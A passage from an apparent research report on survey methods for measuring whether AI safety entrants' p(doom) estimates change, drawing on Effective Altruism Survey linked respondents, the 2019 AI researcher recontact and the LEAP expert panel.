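A rise of one percentage point is a much larger move in log-odds near 0% than near 50%, which is why the choice of scale reversed the sign of excess change in the first invented example. The choice of scale also matters in the tournament, where experts and superforecasters gave estimates before and after their debates. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between them shrank by about half in percentage points but by less than a fifth in log-odds. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that anyone who cares only about ratios would see little convergence.

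Log-odds suit people who think in terms of how many times more likely one outcome is than another, but they magnify careless answers near zero. Someone who hesitates between 1% and 2% can appear to change more than someone who moves from 40% to 50%. Answers of 0% have no log-odds, so researchers must replace them with a small number. A move from 0% to 1% counts as a change of 2.3 in log-odds if they choose 0.1%, and 4.6 if they choose 0.01%. It is safer to report results in both percentage points and log-odds, and to check whether the results depend on how the researchers treat zeros.

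### Lasting change and settled views

Two waves can't show whether a change will last. If someone answers 10% in the first wave and 30% in the second, they may have been persuaded, or they may have a settled view of around 20% and give answers that vary around it. A third answer near 30% would favour the first explanation, and one near 20% would favour the second.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a statistical test. In their "active updating" model, each answer starts from the last one and adds whatever is new, so the second answer is the best guide to the third. In their "settled dispositions" model, each answer is a temporary departure from a fixed personal baseline, so the first two answers are equally good guides. They combined the two in one equation:

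expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here β measures how well the first two answers together predict the third. If φ is 0.5, the first answer is as informative about the third as the second is, which fits settled views. A φ closer to 1 is evidence that at least some people changed in a lasting way.

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 attitudes and behaviours in the US General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of adults three times each between 2006 and 2014. Overall, the results fitted settled views better than lasting change, and most of the observed change seemed to be short-lived or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, on high-profile issues, and in public behaviour such as going to church. Many people who join AI safety are young, and joining is a public act, so their estimates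 may be more likely to change permanently than the typical survey answer.

Each of these panels lasted only four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six longer panels, points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major life transitions. A new career could be one such transition. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the dispute to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. For p(doom), the amount of change matters more, since nobody doubts that some members have changed their minds.

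The test has two weaknesses. Measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5, so lasting change can look like a settled view. With the invented figures above, φ would be about 0.76 even if every true change were permanent. More seriously, α absorbs any shift shared by everyone. If joining the field permanently raised every member's estimate by the same amount, φ would not reflect it. A researcher would have to compare members' average change with outsiders' and check whether the difference remained at the third wave.

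Asking people the same question repeatedly can change their answers. They may form firmer views because someone keeps asking, which would look like updating. They may also repeat an old answer to seem consistent, which would look like a settled view.

### Keeping the question the same

The simplest remedy is to ask a small set of anchor questions in every wave with identical wording, answer format and place in the questionnaire. For p(doom), one question should cover extinction alone and another disempowerment, each with a stated deadline. Respondents could also classify a few short descriptions of possible futures as disempowerment or not. If members' classifications change after they join but outsiders' do not, the members' understanding of the term has probably changed.

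Another useful anchor would be a question with a known answer, such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Panel members whose answers to it became much more accurate might be using small probabilities differently, so researchers should interpret changes in their p(doom) more cautiously. The lightning question should come after the questions about catastrophe so that it doesn't prompt people to give smaller numbers.

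When a question has to change, perhaps because respondents have misunderstood it, the researchers should randomly give half of the panel the old version and half the new one, and use the difference between the halves to estimate the effect of the wording. They should do this separately among members and outsiders, since a term like "disempowerment" may be familiar to only one group. Between such changes, each person should keep the same version. AI Impacts does something similar within each survey, where a respondent who gets fixed years on one timing question gets them on all the others.

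Retesting part of the sample after a week or two would provide the error variance for the formula. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, show how to combine a retest with a test of format. They recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, five of them on forecasting, and gave each person the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys with the answer formats reversed. In a panel on p(doom), a random half of the retest group could switch formats while the rest kept theirs. Changes among those who kept their format would measure ordinary noise, and the difference between the two groups' average changes would measure the effect of the format.

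## The Effective Altruism Survey and its 184 linked respondents

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and then do it. Many AI safety researchers came to the field through it, and its donors paid for much of the early research. Volunteers began surveying its members in 2014, and since 2015 the organisers have asked respondents to rate how much priority AI and other causes should get. The survey has answers from a few of the same people at two dates, which the published surveys of AI researchers and Summit attendees lack.

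Hurford and Barnett (2017) used encrypted email addresses to match 184 people who had answered the survey in both 2015 and 2017. They wanted to check a popular account in which people join the movement to fight global poverty and become more interested in AI as they learn more. If that account is right, at least some of the movement's concern about AI comes from within-person change.

According to .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 2,904 people took part in November 2015, and 2,352 of them considered themselves effective altruists. The 2017 survey, which ran from April to June, had 1,837 self-identified effective altruists. The 184 linked respondents make up about 8% of the first group and 10% of the second, and they answered the two surveys about a year and a half apart.

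### Moves across two thresholds

Among the linked respondents, 36 (19.57%) rated AI as a "top" or "near top" priority in 2017 but not in 2015, and 7 (3.8%) did the reverse. The net shift of 29 was the largest for any cause. The next largest net gain was 14, for work on the far future other than AI, and politics had a net loss of 13.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, shows how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. It leaves out the 141 people who stayed on the same side of the threshold and compares those who crossed it. If b people moved up and c moved down, then

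McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If moves in both directions were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. For AI it is 29² / 43 = 19.6, and a value that large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tries. Careless or changeable answers can't easily explain the result, because if overall support stayed the same, they would move roughly equal numbers of people across the threshold in each direction. Some of the 43 moves are probably such noise, perhaps including all seven downward ones.

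The result for AI is much weaker if only "top priority" counts. By that standard, 24 people moved AI up and 13 moved it down, so the statistic is 11² / 37 = 3.3, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The result for poverty is stronger under this threshold than under the looser one.

| Cause and threshold | Moved up | Moved down | Net | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, "top" or "near top" | 36 | 7 | +29 | 19.6 |
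| AI, "top" only | 24 | 13 | +11 | 3.3 |
| Poverty, "top" or "near top" | 9 | 17 | −8 | 2.5 |
| Poverty, "top" only | 11 | 35 | −24 | 12.5 |

At least 12 of the 36 people who moved AI up across the lower threshold stopped at "near top", since only 24 people moved it to the top. At least 18 of the 35 who took poverty out of first place still rated it near the top. Many members seem to have added AI to their main priorities without putting it first, and to have kept poverty as a main priority when they no longer put it first.

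First-place support for AI rose by a net 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the shift could have been close to zero or as high as 12. This result therefore doesn't show that support stayed flat. At the lower threshold, the net shift was 16 points, with a margin of about 7. A researcher who saw both results before choosing a threshold could report either a striking shift towards AI or no significant shift. The lower-threshold result is still strong enough to remain significant after correcting for tests of several causes and thresholds.

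### Veterans and newcomers

Hurford and Barnett also used the whole 2017 sample to compare veterans, who had learned of effective altruism by 2013, with people who learned of it later. About half of the veterans rated AI as a top or near-top priority. A smaller share of newcomers did so, and they gave more priority to reducing poverty. Moving the cutoff to other years between 2011 and 2015 made little difference.

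This result agrees with the linked sample, and Hurford and Barnett took the two together as a sign that exposure to the movement makes people more likely to support AI safety. But the veteran–newcomer comparison is a cross-section, so it has the same weakness as the census comparison of recent and long-settled immigrants. Veterans may have favoured AI safety from the start, and early members who didn't may have left before 2017.

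The poverty answers show that this is a real danger. If time in the movement alone turned people away from poverty as a cause, newcomers should have favored it more than veterans did in both surveys. They did in 2017, but in 2015 they favored it less. The newcomers of 2015 and 2017 probably held different views when they arrived, and Hurford and Barnett accepted that this could explain the gap between veterans and newcomers. They compared the two surveys in this way only for poverty, so differences between cohorts could also explain the gap on AI.

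There is some reason to suspect that it does. In 2015 LessWrong was the most common way respondents had first heard about effective altruism, at 20%. Members of that forum had been discussing the dangers of AI for years, so people who came from there may have been worried about AI before they heard of effective altruism. If later cohorts came from places where fewer people discussed AI, veterans would look more concerned than newcomers even if nobody had changed their mind.

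Differences between places are just as hard to interpret. In 2017, 63% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI as a top or near top priority, compared with 45% elsewhere. Worried people may move to the Bay Area to work at the many AI safety organisations there, or residents may persuade one another.

The linked sample compares each person's answers over time, so it avoids the problem of differing cohorts. It therefore provides much better evidence of change than the veteran–newcomer comparison, even though it is about a tenth of the size.

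### Who answered twice

The linked respondents are unlikely to be typical members. Wildeford (named Hurford in the 2017 analysis) reports in *EA Survey 2018* that 16% of the effective altruists who gave an email address in 2015 answered again in 2017 under the same address. If the 184 are those 16%, about 1,150 people gave an address in 2015, roughly half of the effective altruists in that survey, and about 970 of them could not be linked.

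Some of the 970 had changed their email address, and others may never have seen the second survey. According to McGeoch and Hurford, the organisers publicised it in 2017 through newsletters, forums, Facebook groups and local groups. The organisers also emailed everyone who had left an address in earlier surveys, but only three people completed the survey because of the emails. Nearly all of the linked respondents therefore seem to have reached it another way, so most were probably still following the movement's channels.

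The organisers also analysed only people who said they could, "however loosely", be described as effective altruists. This would have excluded someone who completed both surveys but had stopped identifying with the movement because she thought it had become obsessed with AI. The linked sample would therefore omit any fall in her rating of AI.

These losses could matter a great deal. The linked respondents had a net shift towards AI of 29 people. If the other 970 or so had a net shift away from AI of just 3%, the two would cancel out, and the 2015 respondents as a whole would have been no keener on AI than before, despite the shift among the 184. There is no evidence that the missing people moved away from AI, but nobody knows what they thought in 2017.

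The organisers offered past respondents a shorter "Donations Only" version of the 2017 survey. Judging by its name, this version left out the questions about causes. If some of the 184 chose it, fewer than 184 people rated AI twice, and the true percentages of movers are higher than the published ones. McNemar's test would be unaffected, because it uses only the people who crossed the threshold.

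### Missing baselines and outsiders

Even if every respondent had been linked, the survey couldn't measure entry selection. Everyone in the 2015 analysis already considered themselves an effective altruist, so their first answers can't serve as a baseline for how much they cared about AI before joining. One reader of the 2015 results pointed out that 37% of respondents had first got involved that year and another 24% the year before. Some of these people may not have changed their views much by November 2015, but others may have changed them quickly in their first few months. Joining effective altruism is also not the same as joining AI safety. Most of the 184 probably never worked in AI safety, and those who later did may have become more interested in AI before they entered the field.

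The surveys also had no comparison group outside the movement. AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, between the two surveys. News like this may have made AI seem more important to many people who had never heard of effective altruism. Without knowing how outsiders' views changed, one can't tell how much of the net shift of 29 was excess change.

Comparing recent joiners with veterans in the linked data might be a partial substitute. Both groups saw the same news between the two surveys, but recent joiners were meeting many of the movement's arguments for the first time. If recent joiners moved towards AI much faster than veterans did, the news alone would be an unlikely explanation. If both groups moved equally, learning about the movement's ideas would be a less likely explanation. However, veterans who already rated AI highly had less room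 to move up, and dividing 184 people into two groups would give wide margins of error. McGeoch and Hurford link to the code and anonymised data for the 2017 survey, so someone may be able to make this comparison if the public files still show which answers came from the same person.

### Priority and probability

A more basic limitation is that respondents rated AI as a priority but gave no probability of catastrophe, so a change in a person's rating may not reflect a change in their p(doom). Someone who has always put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% might start rating AI as the top priority because she now cares more about future generations, or because she has learned that few people work on the problem. Someone else might raise his estimate from 5% to 30%, decide that nothing can be done, and lower his priority rating for AI.

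Respondents could also give AI a high priority for reasons other than danger. One reader of the 2017 analysis objected to treating AI as a single cause, because AI would affect almost every part of the long-run future. He preferred to see it as an unusually powerful way to improve that future. People who agreed with him would have reason to rank AI highly even if they thought catastrophe unlikely.

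Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that respondents to the 2024 survey gave AI a higher priority if they cared more about the long-term future or were more willing to back interventions with a small chance of a large effect. A member who adopted these views after joining might well change her rating of AI without changing her p(doom).

A rise in p(doom) would probably lead most people to give AI a higher priority, so the linked sample is weak evidence that members' estimates rose too. But nobody can convert a net shift of 29 people into percentage points of p(doom), and the shift can't supply any of the missing terms in the decomposition.

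### Rising support in later surveys

Support for AI as a cause kept growing in later surveys. About 16% of respondents called it the top priority in 2017, and about 35% did in 2024. By then about 70% rated it as a top or near top priority, and Ballan reports that only AI and animal welfare had risen steadily since the organisers began asking about them. Part of the increase may come from a change in how many top priorities respondents could choose. Rethink Priorities explain that the organisers asked for just one in 2018. In 2019 people could choose several, and 16.5% of those who chose any top priority chose more than one.

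These surveys are repeated cross-sections, so the increase could come from newcomers, departures, changes of mind or a different mix of respondents. When climate change overtook AI as the second most popular top priority in the 2019 survey, Rethink Charity, one of the organisers, noted that without panel data nobody could tell whether longtime members had changed their minds, the movement had recruited more people who cared about climate change, or the survey had reached a different part of the movement.

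In the same report, the organisers tried to measure change by asking members about their past views. Of the 1,944 people who answered, 42% said they now prioritised a different cause from when they first got involved. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty. The organisers also made people choose one broad cause, and 55% of those who picked the long-term future, which includes AI, had changed cause since joining. The other 45% had presumably cared most about it from the start.

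Entry selection and within-person change therefore appear to have contributed about equally to support for long-term causes. But some of the 55% may have moved from one long-term cause to another, and the figures depend on people remembering their earlier priorities correctly. The figures also exclude everyone who had left the community. If members who disliked the focus on the long-term future were more likely to leave, people who had come to support it would be overrepresented among those who remained.

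### Engagement with the movement

Since 2019 the organisers have also asked people how engaged they are with effective altruism. Highly engaged respondents consistently prioritise AI more, while less engaged respondents prioritise climate change and global poverty more. In the 2022 survey, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to long-term causes, compared with 26% of the less engaged. Ballan describes engagement as by far the strongest predictor of priorities in 2024.

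People may come to care about AI as they become more involved in the movement, and highly engaged members were more likely to say in 2019 that they had changed cause. But people who already cared about AI may also have become more involved because the movement offered them more jobs, funding and colleagues. Others may have lost interest because they disagreed with its priorities. One reader of the 2020 results knew many people who had drifted away partly because they felt that the movement was replacing concrete benefits now with speculation about the future. The survey team thought that such departures could explain part of the link between engagement and concern about AI. Disagreement over causes was among the most common reasons members gave for becoming less interested in the movement. Engagement can also fall for reasons unrelated to causes, such as the November 2022 collapse of FTX,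 a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors.

In 2019, people who had got involved through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages work on AI safety, had 1.9 times the odds of giving AI a higher rating, after adjustment for other characteristics. Because this measures how people joined, it suggests that some of the difference existed from the start, although 80,000 Hours may itself have persuaded them. Members of LessWrong had 2.5 times the odds of other respondents, but people can join a forum before or after they start to worry about AI. The models behind these figures explained only 2–11% of the variation in ratings, and Rethink Charity warned against reading them as evidence that involvement changes people's minds.

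In the 2020 data, people's priorities were more closely associated with their engagement than with the number of years they had spent in the movement. At a given level of engagement, priorities mostly varied little with time since joining. This is some evidence against the idea that members become steadily more concerned about AI just by staying, but it doesn't rule out an effect of exposure. If time in the movement makes people more engaged, and engagement makes them care more about AI, comparing only people with the same engagement would hide the effect.

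Engagement also affects comparisons between surveys. Highly engaged people made up 44% of respondents in 2019 and 55% in 2022. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents and 26% of the others prioritised only long-term causes. At those rates, the change in the sample would by itself raise the overall share by about 2 percentage points. It can't explain the whole increase in support for AI between those years, because ratings rose in both engagement groups. But people can move between the groups, so the rise within each group doesn't show that individuals changed their minds.

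### The later links

The organisers could have used linked answers to investigate many of these possibilities. Wildeford found that 27% of the people who gave an email address in 2017 returned under the same address in 2018, compared with 16% between 2015 and 2017. He used the links to study how long people stay in the movement and did not compare their priorities. Nobody appears to have published a linked analysis of priorities since.

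The organisers probably still have the data for a panel. In 2022 they could pre-fill some answers for people who had taken the 2020 survey and agreed to share their data, so they could link at least some respondents across those years. If they also pre-filled the cause ratings, respondents might have left old answers unchanged, and the linked data would understate how much people had changed their minds. When discussing the 2020 results, the survey team had also said that tracking people across years might help with the problem of members dropping out at different rates.

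Some people have answered at least three times. Wildeford found that 15% of those who gave an address in 2015 returned in 2018, or about 170 people if 1,150 gave one. Those who also answered in 2017 would have three ratings of AI. With enough such people, the organisers could apply the test that Kiley and Vaisey used on the General Social Survey, to see whether members who raised their rating of AI in 2017 still rated it as highly a year later. This group would be even smaller than the original 184, so it would be better to start with later surveys, which have more respondents and a question about engagement. Those surveys could also show whether people gave AI a higher priority before they became more engaged, or only afterwards.

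## Two panels of AI experts

The linked answers in the Effective Altruism Survey have no comparison group. AI experts outside the movement would be a natural one, and two projects have surveyed some of the same experts more than once. Their questions were mainly about how soon AI will reach certain milestones or how important it will become, but both projects also collected answers about how bad the outcomes could be.

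### The researchers recontacted in 2019

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016, and 84 replied (24%). After excluding unusable answers, the researchers could match 49 people's 2016 forecasts of high-level machine intelligence with forecasts they made a little over three years later. High-level machine intelligence is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

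As a group, the 49 initially gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2062, but later moved that date to 2076. The researchers also surveyed a fresh sample of people who had published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2018. This sample's date was 2060, only two years later than the full 2016 sample's date of 2058. The cross-sections alone would suggest that researchers' views had barely changed, while the panel alone might suggest that they had become much less confident in rapid progress.

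The 14-year delay is the difference between two group forecasts, not the typical change in one person's forecast. Each respondent gave three numbers, such as the years until they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. To get each group forecast, Zhang and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve to each person's numbers, took the median of each parameter across the group, and read the 50% date off the resulting curve. The average change within individuals was not statistically significant.

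### Why the panel and the cross-sections disagree

Only 14% of the people who replied in 2019 had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect advanced AI sooner. This may be why the panel started at 2062 and the full sample at 2058. This difference can't by itself explain the panel's later shift, because the panel contains the same people in both years. It would matter only if the people who didn't reply had changed their minds by a different amount.

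Forecasts in the cross-sections could also have stayed steady because newcomers gave earlier dates while established researchers moved theirs later. The 2019 data give this explanation little support, since researchers' forecasts were not significantly associated with years since their first degree.

A change of definition is a more likely explanation. The recontacted researchers got the 2016 question again, but the fresh sample was asked about *human-level* machine intelligence, which only requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, so people should expect it sooner. The fresh sample might have given a date well after 2060 if asked the original question.

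The panel's shift may also be mostly noise. As in 2016, some people answered for fixed years and others for fixed probabilities. The 49 matched people had the same format both times. Their median answers were:

| Question | People | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 20 years | 22 | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 27 | 17 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 27 | 47 | 40 |
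| Years until a 90% chance | 27 | 97 | 100 |

The 22 people in the first format became much more doubtful. If their expectations had stayed the same, their answers should have risen slightly, because "within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second. The other 27 hardly changed their forecasts, and their median date for a 50% chance moved slightly earlier, from about 2063 to about 2060. The delay in the combined forecast therefore seems to come almost entirely from the first 22 people.

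If the survey year had made no difference, a shift as large as the panel's would still occur about one time in ten, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Tested separately, the 22 people's answers changed significantly (p = 0.026) and the 27 people's did not (p = 0.86). But with two tests, each p-value should be below 0.025, which the first result just misses. It is hard to see why real news about AI would make one group move its forecasts later and leave the other's unchanged.

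The same team asked about narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, and again the panel and the cross-sections disagreed. In the cross-sections, 13 of 18 milestones moved closer. Among people matched across both surveys who gave the year when a milestone would reach a set probability, milestones moved further away (p = 0.04). The 2016 survey had asked when each milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would have achieved it and made it public. This wording change could explain the later dates in the panel but not the earlier dates in the cross-sections. The panel's p-value was also calculated as if one person's answers about different milestones were independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

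### What the matched researchers expected AI to do to humanity

In both years, respondents also answered AI Impacts' question about five possible long-run effects of AI. Zhang and colleagues scored these from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad" and calculated each person's expected score. The 68 people who answered both times averaged 0.48 in 2016, and their average fell by 0.006, with a margin of error of ±0.18.

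The full samples became slightly more optimistic over the same period. Their average score rose by 0.09 (p = 0.08), and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 5% to 2%. The 2% is unusual, since the median in AI Impacts' own surveys has stayed at 5%. The matched people didn't become more optimistic, so the fall may reflect who answered in 2019 rather than a change of mind, but the difference is too small for the data to confirm this.

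The published tables don't show what probability the 68 matched people gave to the worst outcome, and the average score is a poor substitute. Someone who moved twenty percentage points out of "neutral", ten to "extremely good" and ten to "extremely bad", would have the same score as before. Moving one point from the best outcome to the worst lowers the score by 0.04, so an average rise of almost 5 points in the worst outcome would fall within the margin of error. If the points came from "on balance bad" instead, each would lower the score by only 0.01, and an even larger rise could go undetected.

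Anyone with the matched data could calculate the average change in that one answer, which would directly estimate N_P − B_P, the outsiders' change, from 2016 to 2019. With 68 people the estimate would be imprecise, but it would not require a new survey.

### Who joined LEAP, and who kept answering

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first continuous panel of AI experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues know of two earlier attempts to match experts' answers across surveys, the 2019 recontact and the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The 2022 survey linked some respondents to their 2016 answers. If those links include the question about extremely bad outcomes, they could show how outsiders'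 estimates changed over six years.

The institute invited highly cited AI researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists, technical staff at AI companies, researchers at policy institutes, and people on *TIME* magazine's lists of influential figures in AI. To avoid recruiting groups of like-minded friends, it asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

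In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy experts, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees and 68 economists. Of these, 280 came from the institute's lists of about 4,000 people, a participation rate of 7%. Most of the other 59 were presumably referrals. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had participated diligently in the institute's earlier studies.

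Experts receive $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, plus prizes for accurate forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The 23% doesn't quite match this count, because at most 339 experts can have completed the first wave, and a fall to 277 would be at most 18%. By either figure, most of the early losses came straight after the first survey.

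By spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first and the eighth wave. At most 399 completed the first, so at least 66% of them returned nine months later. That is much higher than the 24% response rate to the 2019 recontact, though that recontact came after more than three years without monthly contact.

Murphy and colleagues name attrition as a risk and plan to monitor it. They sent extra invitations when too few people enrolled, but they don't describe a scheme for replacing people who drop out. Replacements would keep the monthly averages representative, but the new panelists would have no first-wave answers to compare with their later ones.

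The institute tagged 28% of the panel's respondents as having ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people it invited. Staff of the top AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. When the researchers reweighted the answers to match the invitees, the results of the first three waves barely changed, but those waves were about AI's progress and adoption. Effective altruists may differ more from other experts on questions about catastrophe, so reweighting could matter more there.

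### Nine months of change in AI's expected importance

In its eighth wave, held in April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time. The question, first asked in summer 2025, was how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of an epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists assigned a probability to each level, so an expected level can be calculated for each person.

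The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages:

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If these percentages refer to the 264 matched experts and superforecasters, about 40 people moved up by more than one level and about 29 moved down by more than one. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (McNemar's statistic is 1.8).

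Noise alone could also produce large moves in both directions. If changes follow a bell curve, shares of 15% and 11% imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels and an average rise of about 0.08. Errors of around 0.6 levels in each answer would create that much spread even if nobody changed their mind. Errors of that size are quite possible when people must distribute 100% over a list of levels and may not remember what they wrote nine months earlier. The same figures would arise if a quarter of the panel had changed their minds, some in each direction. A quick retest would help tell these explanations apart.

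The implied average rise of 0.08 is well below the rise among experts or superforecasters. It is close to the public's 0.07, so the percentages may include the public. If so, the experts' estimates could have moved less symmetrically than it looks.

The rise in the experts' average is less likely to be noise. At most 60 of the 264 were superforecasters, so at least 204 were experts. If their changes also had a standard deviation of 0.9, their average change would have a margin of error of about 0.12, smaller than the rise of 0.20. The superforecasters' rise of 0.39 also exceeds its margin of error, which is a little over 0.2. Both groups probably came to expect more from AI, even if many of the individual changes are noise.

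The Forecasting Research Institute also reports which level people thought most likely. The share of matched experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. This share can rise a lot even when people change their forecasts only slightly, because someone who raises their probability of level 8 from 34% to 36% can switch to it as their top choice. The average, which changed by 0.20 levels, is a better guide to how much people changed their minds.

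LEAP's comparison groups help to explain the rise. The experts rose by 0.13 levels relative to the public, but superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their accuracy on mostly geopolitical questions, rose about twice as much as the experts. Something other than professional contact with AI must have moved the superforecasters, most likely AI's rapid progress during those months. A comparison with the public alone might have suggested that the experts rose because working with AI had made them more impressed by it.

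Taking part in the panel may also change members' views. They can compare their forecasts with everyone else's when the institute publishes results. Superforecasters started 0.36 levels below the experts and finished 0.17 below, as one would expect if some of them had moved towards the experts after seeing their answers. Panellists also spend time each month thinking about AI and reading the background material supplied with the questions. Their views may therefore change more than those of experts who never joined, or change in different ways.

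A rise in forecasts of AI's importance also can't be read as a rise in p(doom). In the eighth wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The superforecasters, who were the most optimistic group, had also raised their forecast of AI's importance the most.

### A first wave on catastrophe

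LEAP asked about catastrophe in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause one if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as merely a capable assistant, and if it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

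| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from AI Impacts or the Summit on Existential Security, because LEAP would count a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, which is not extinction, and would not count a peaceful but permanent loss of human control, which the Summit would. The two columns also can't be combined into an overall estimate without each expert's probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress. LEAP's published scenario forecasts can't supply these probabilities because they predict how panellists will vote,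 as the institute clarified in 2025.

Asking only for conditional estimates can miss a change in an expert's overall estimate. Suppose an expert gives a 2% risk under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and sees a 20% chance that progress will be rapid. Ignoring the moderate scenario, her overall estimate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If she later decides that rapid progress has a 60% chance, her overall estimate rises to 6.8%, but a second wave of this question would show no change because both of her conditional answers stay the same. LEAP could avoid the problem by also asking for the overall probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

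It has already asked one overall question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Repeating the question would show whether people had become more worried about AI accidents and attacks, though a rise would be weak evidence of greater fear of extinction.

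No second wave on catastrophe seems to have appeared yet. The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, dealt with the possible benefits of AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports no repeat of the risk questions. Murphy and colleagues planned to start revisiting old questions in the panel's second year, which began in mid-2026, so the ninth wave may still become a baseline for measuring change. However, the same conditions can be reused only until the end of 2030, because panellists will then know how fast progress was and at least one of the two columns will describe a scenario that didn't happen.

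### Safety staff the panels can't pick out

LEAP sorts experts by discipline or sector and has no category for AI safety. A safety researcher who works at Anthropic would count as an industry employee, one at a university as a computer scientist, and one at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, as a policy expert. The closest match is the tag for ties to effective altruism, which covers people who work on AI safety but also anyone who has publicly endorsed the movement or whose employer has received money linked to it. Murphy and colleagues deliberately made the tag broad to get an upper limit on the movement's presence.

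An analyst could still compare how tagged and untagged experts changed. If 28% of the 204 matched experts carry the tag, about 57 are tagged and 147 are not. On the question about AI's importance, the difference between the two groups' average changes would have a margin of error of nearly 0.3 levels, which is larger than the rise among experts overall. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the tag doesn't separate people who work on AI safety from people who only sympathise with those who do.

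The 2019 survey has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues recorded how familiar the fresh sample was with AI safety, which doesn't show whether respondents worked in the field. With only 49 matched forecasts, there would have been few safety researchers to study anyway.

Neither project reports estimates from the same people before and after they joined AI safety, so neither can measure entry selection or the change that follows joining. LEAP could begin to measure both by asking participants every year whether they work on AI safety, in addition to asking for their main affiliation when they enrol, as it does now. Because it follows individuals rather than jobs, it could also keep surveying those who leave the field.

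If 2% of the 339 experts moved into AI safety each year, LEAP would include only about 20 such moves in three years, assuming nobody dropped out. If changes in p(doom) varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average change among those 20 would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so researchers could detect only a large effect of joining. To measure a smaller one, they would have to recruit people who are already likely to enter the field.

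## Baseline surveys of applicants to fellowships and courses

Applicants to AI safety fellowships and courses are unusually likely to enter the field, so a survey of them would catch far more new entrants than LEAP can expect to. Application forms are also the easiest place to record a baseline. Applicants fill them in before the programme has taught them anything, and the form is the same for those who are later rejected. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* estimates that one fellowship's application takes most people 2–4 hours. A question about p(doom) would add a minute or two.

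### Economics students as a precedent

Economists have faced a similar question about their own students, who tend to behave less generously than others in experiments. Selfish people may choose economics, or studying models of self-interested people may make students more selfish.

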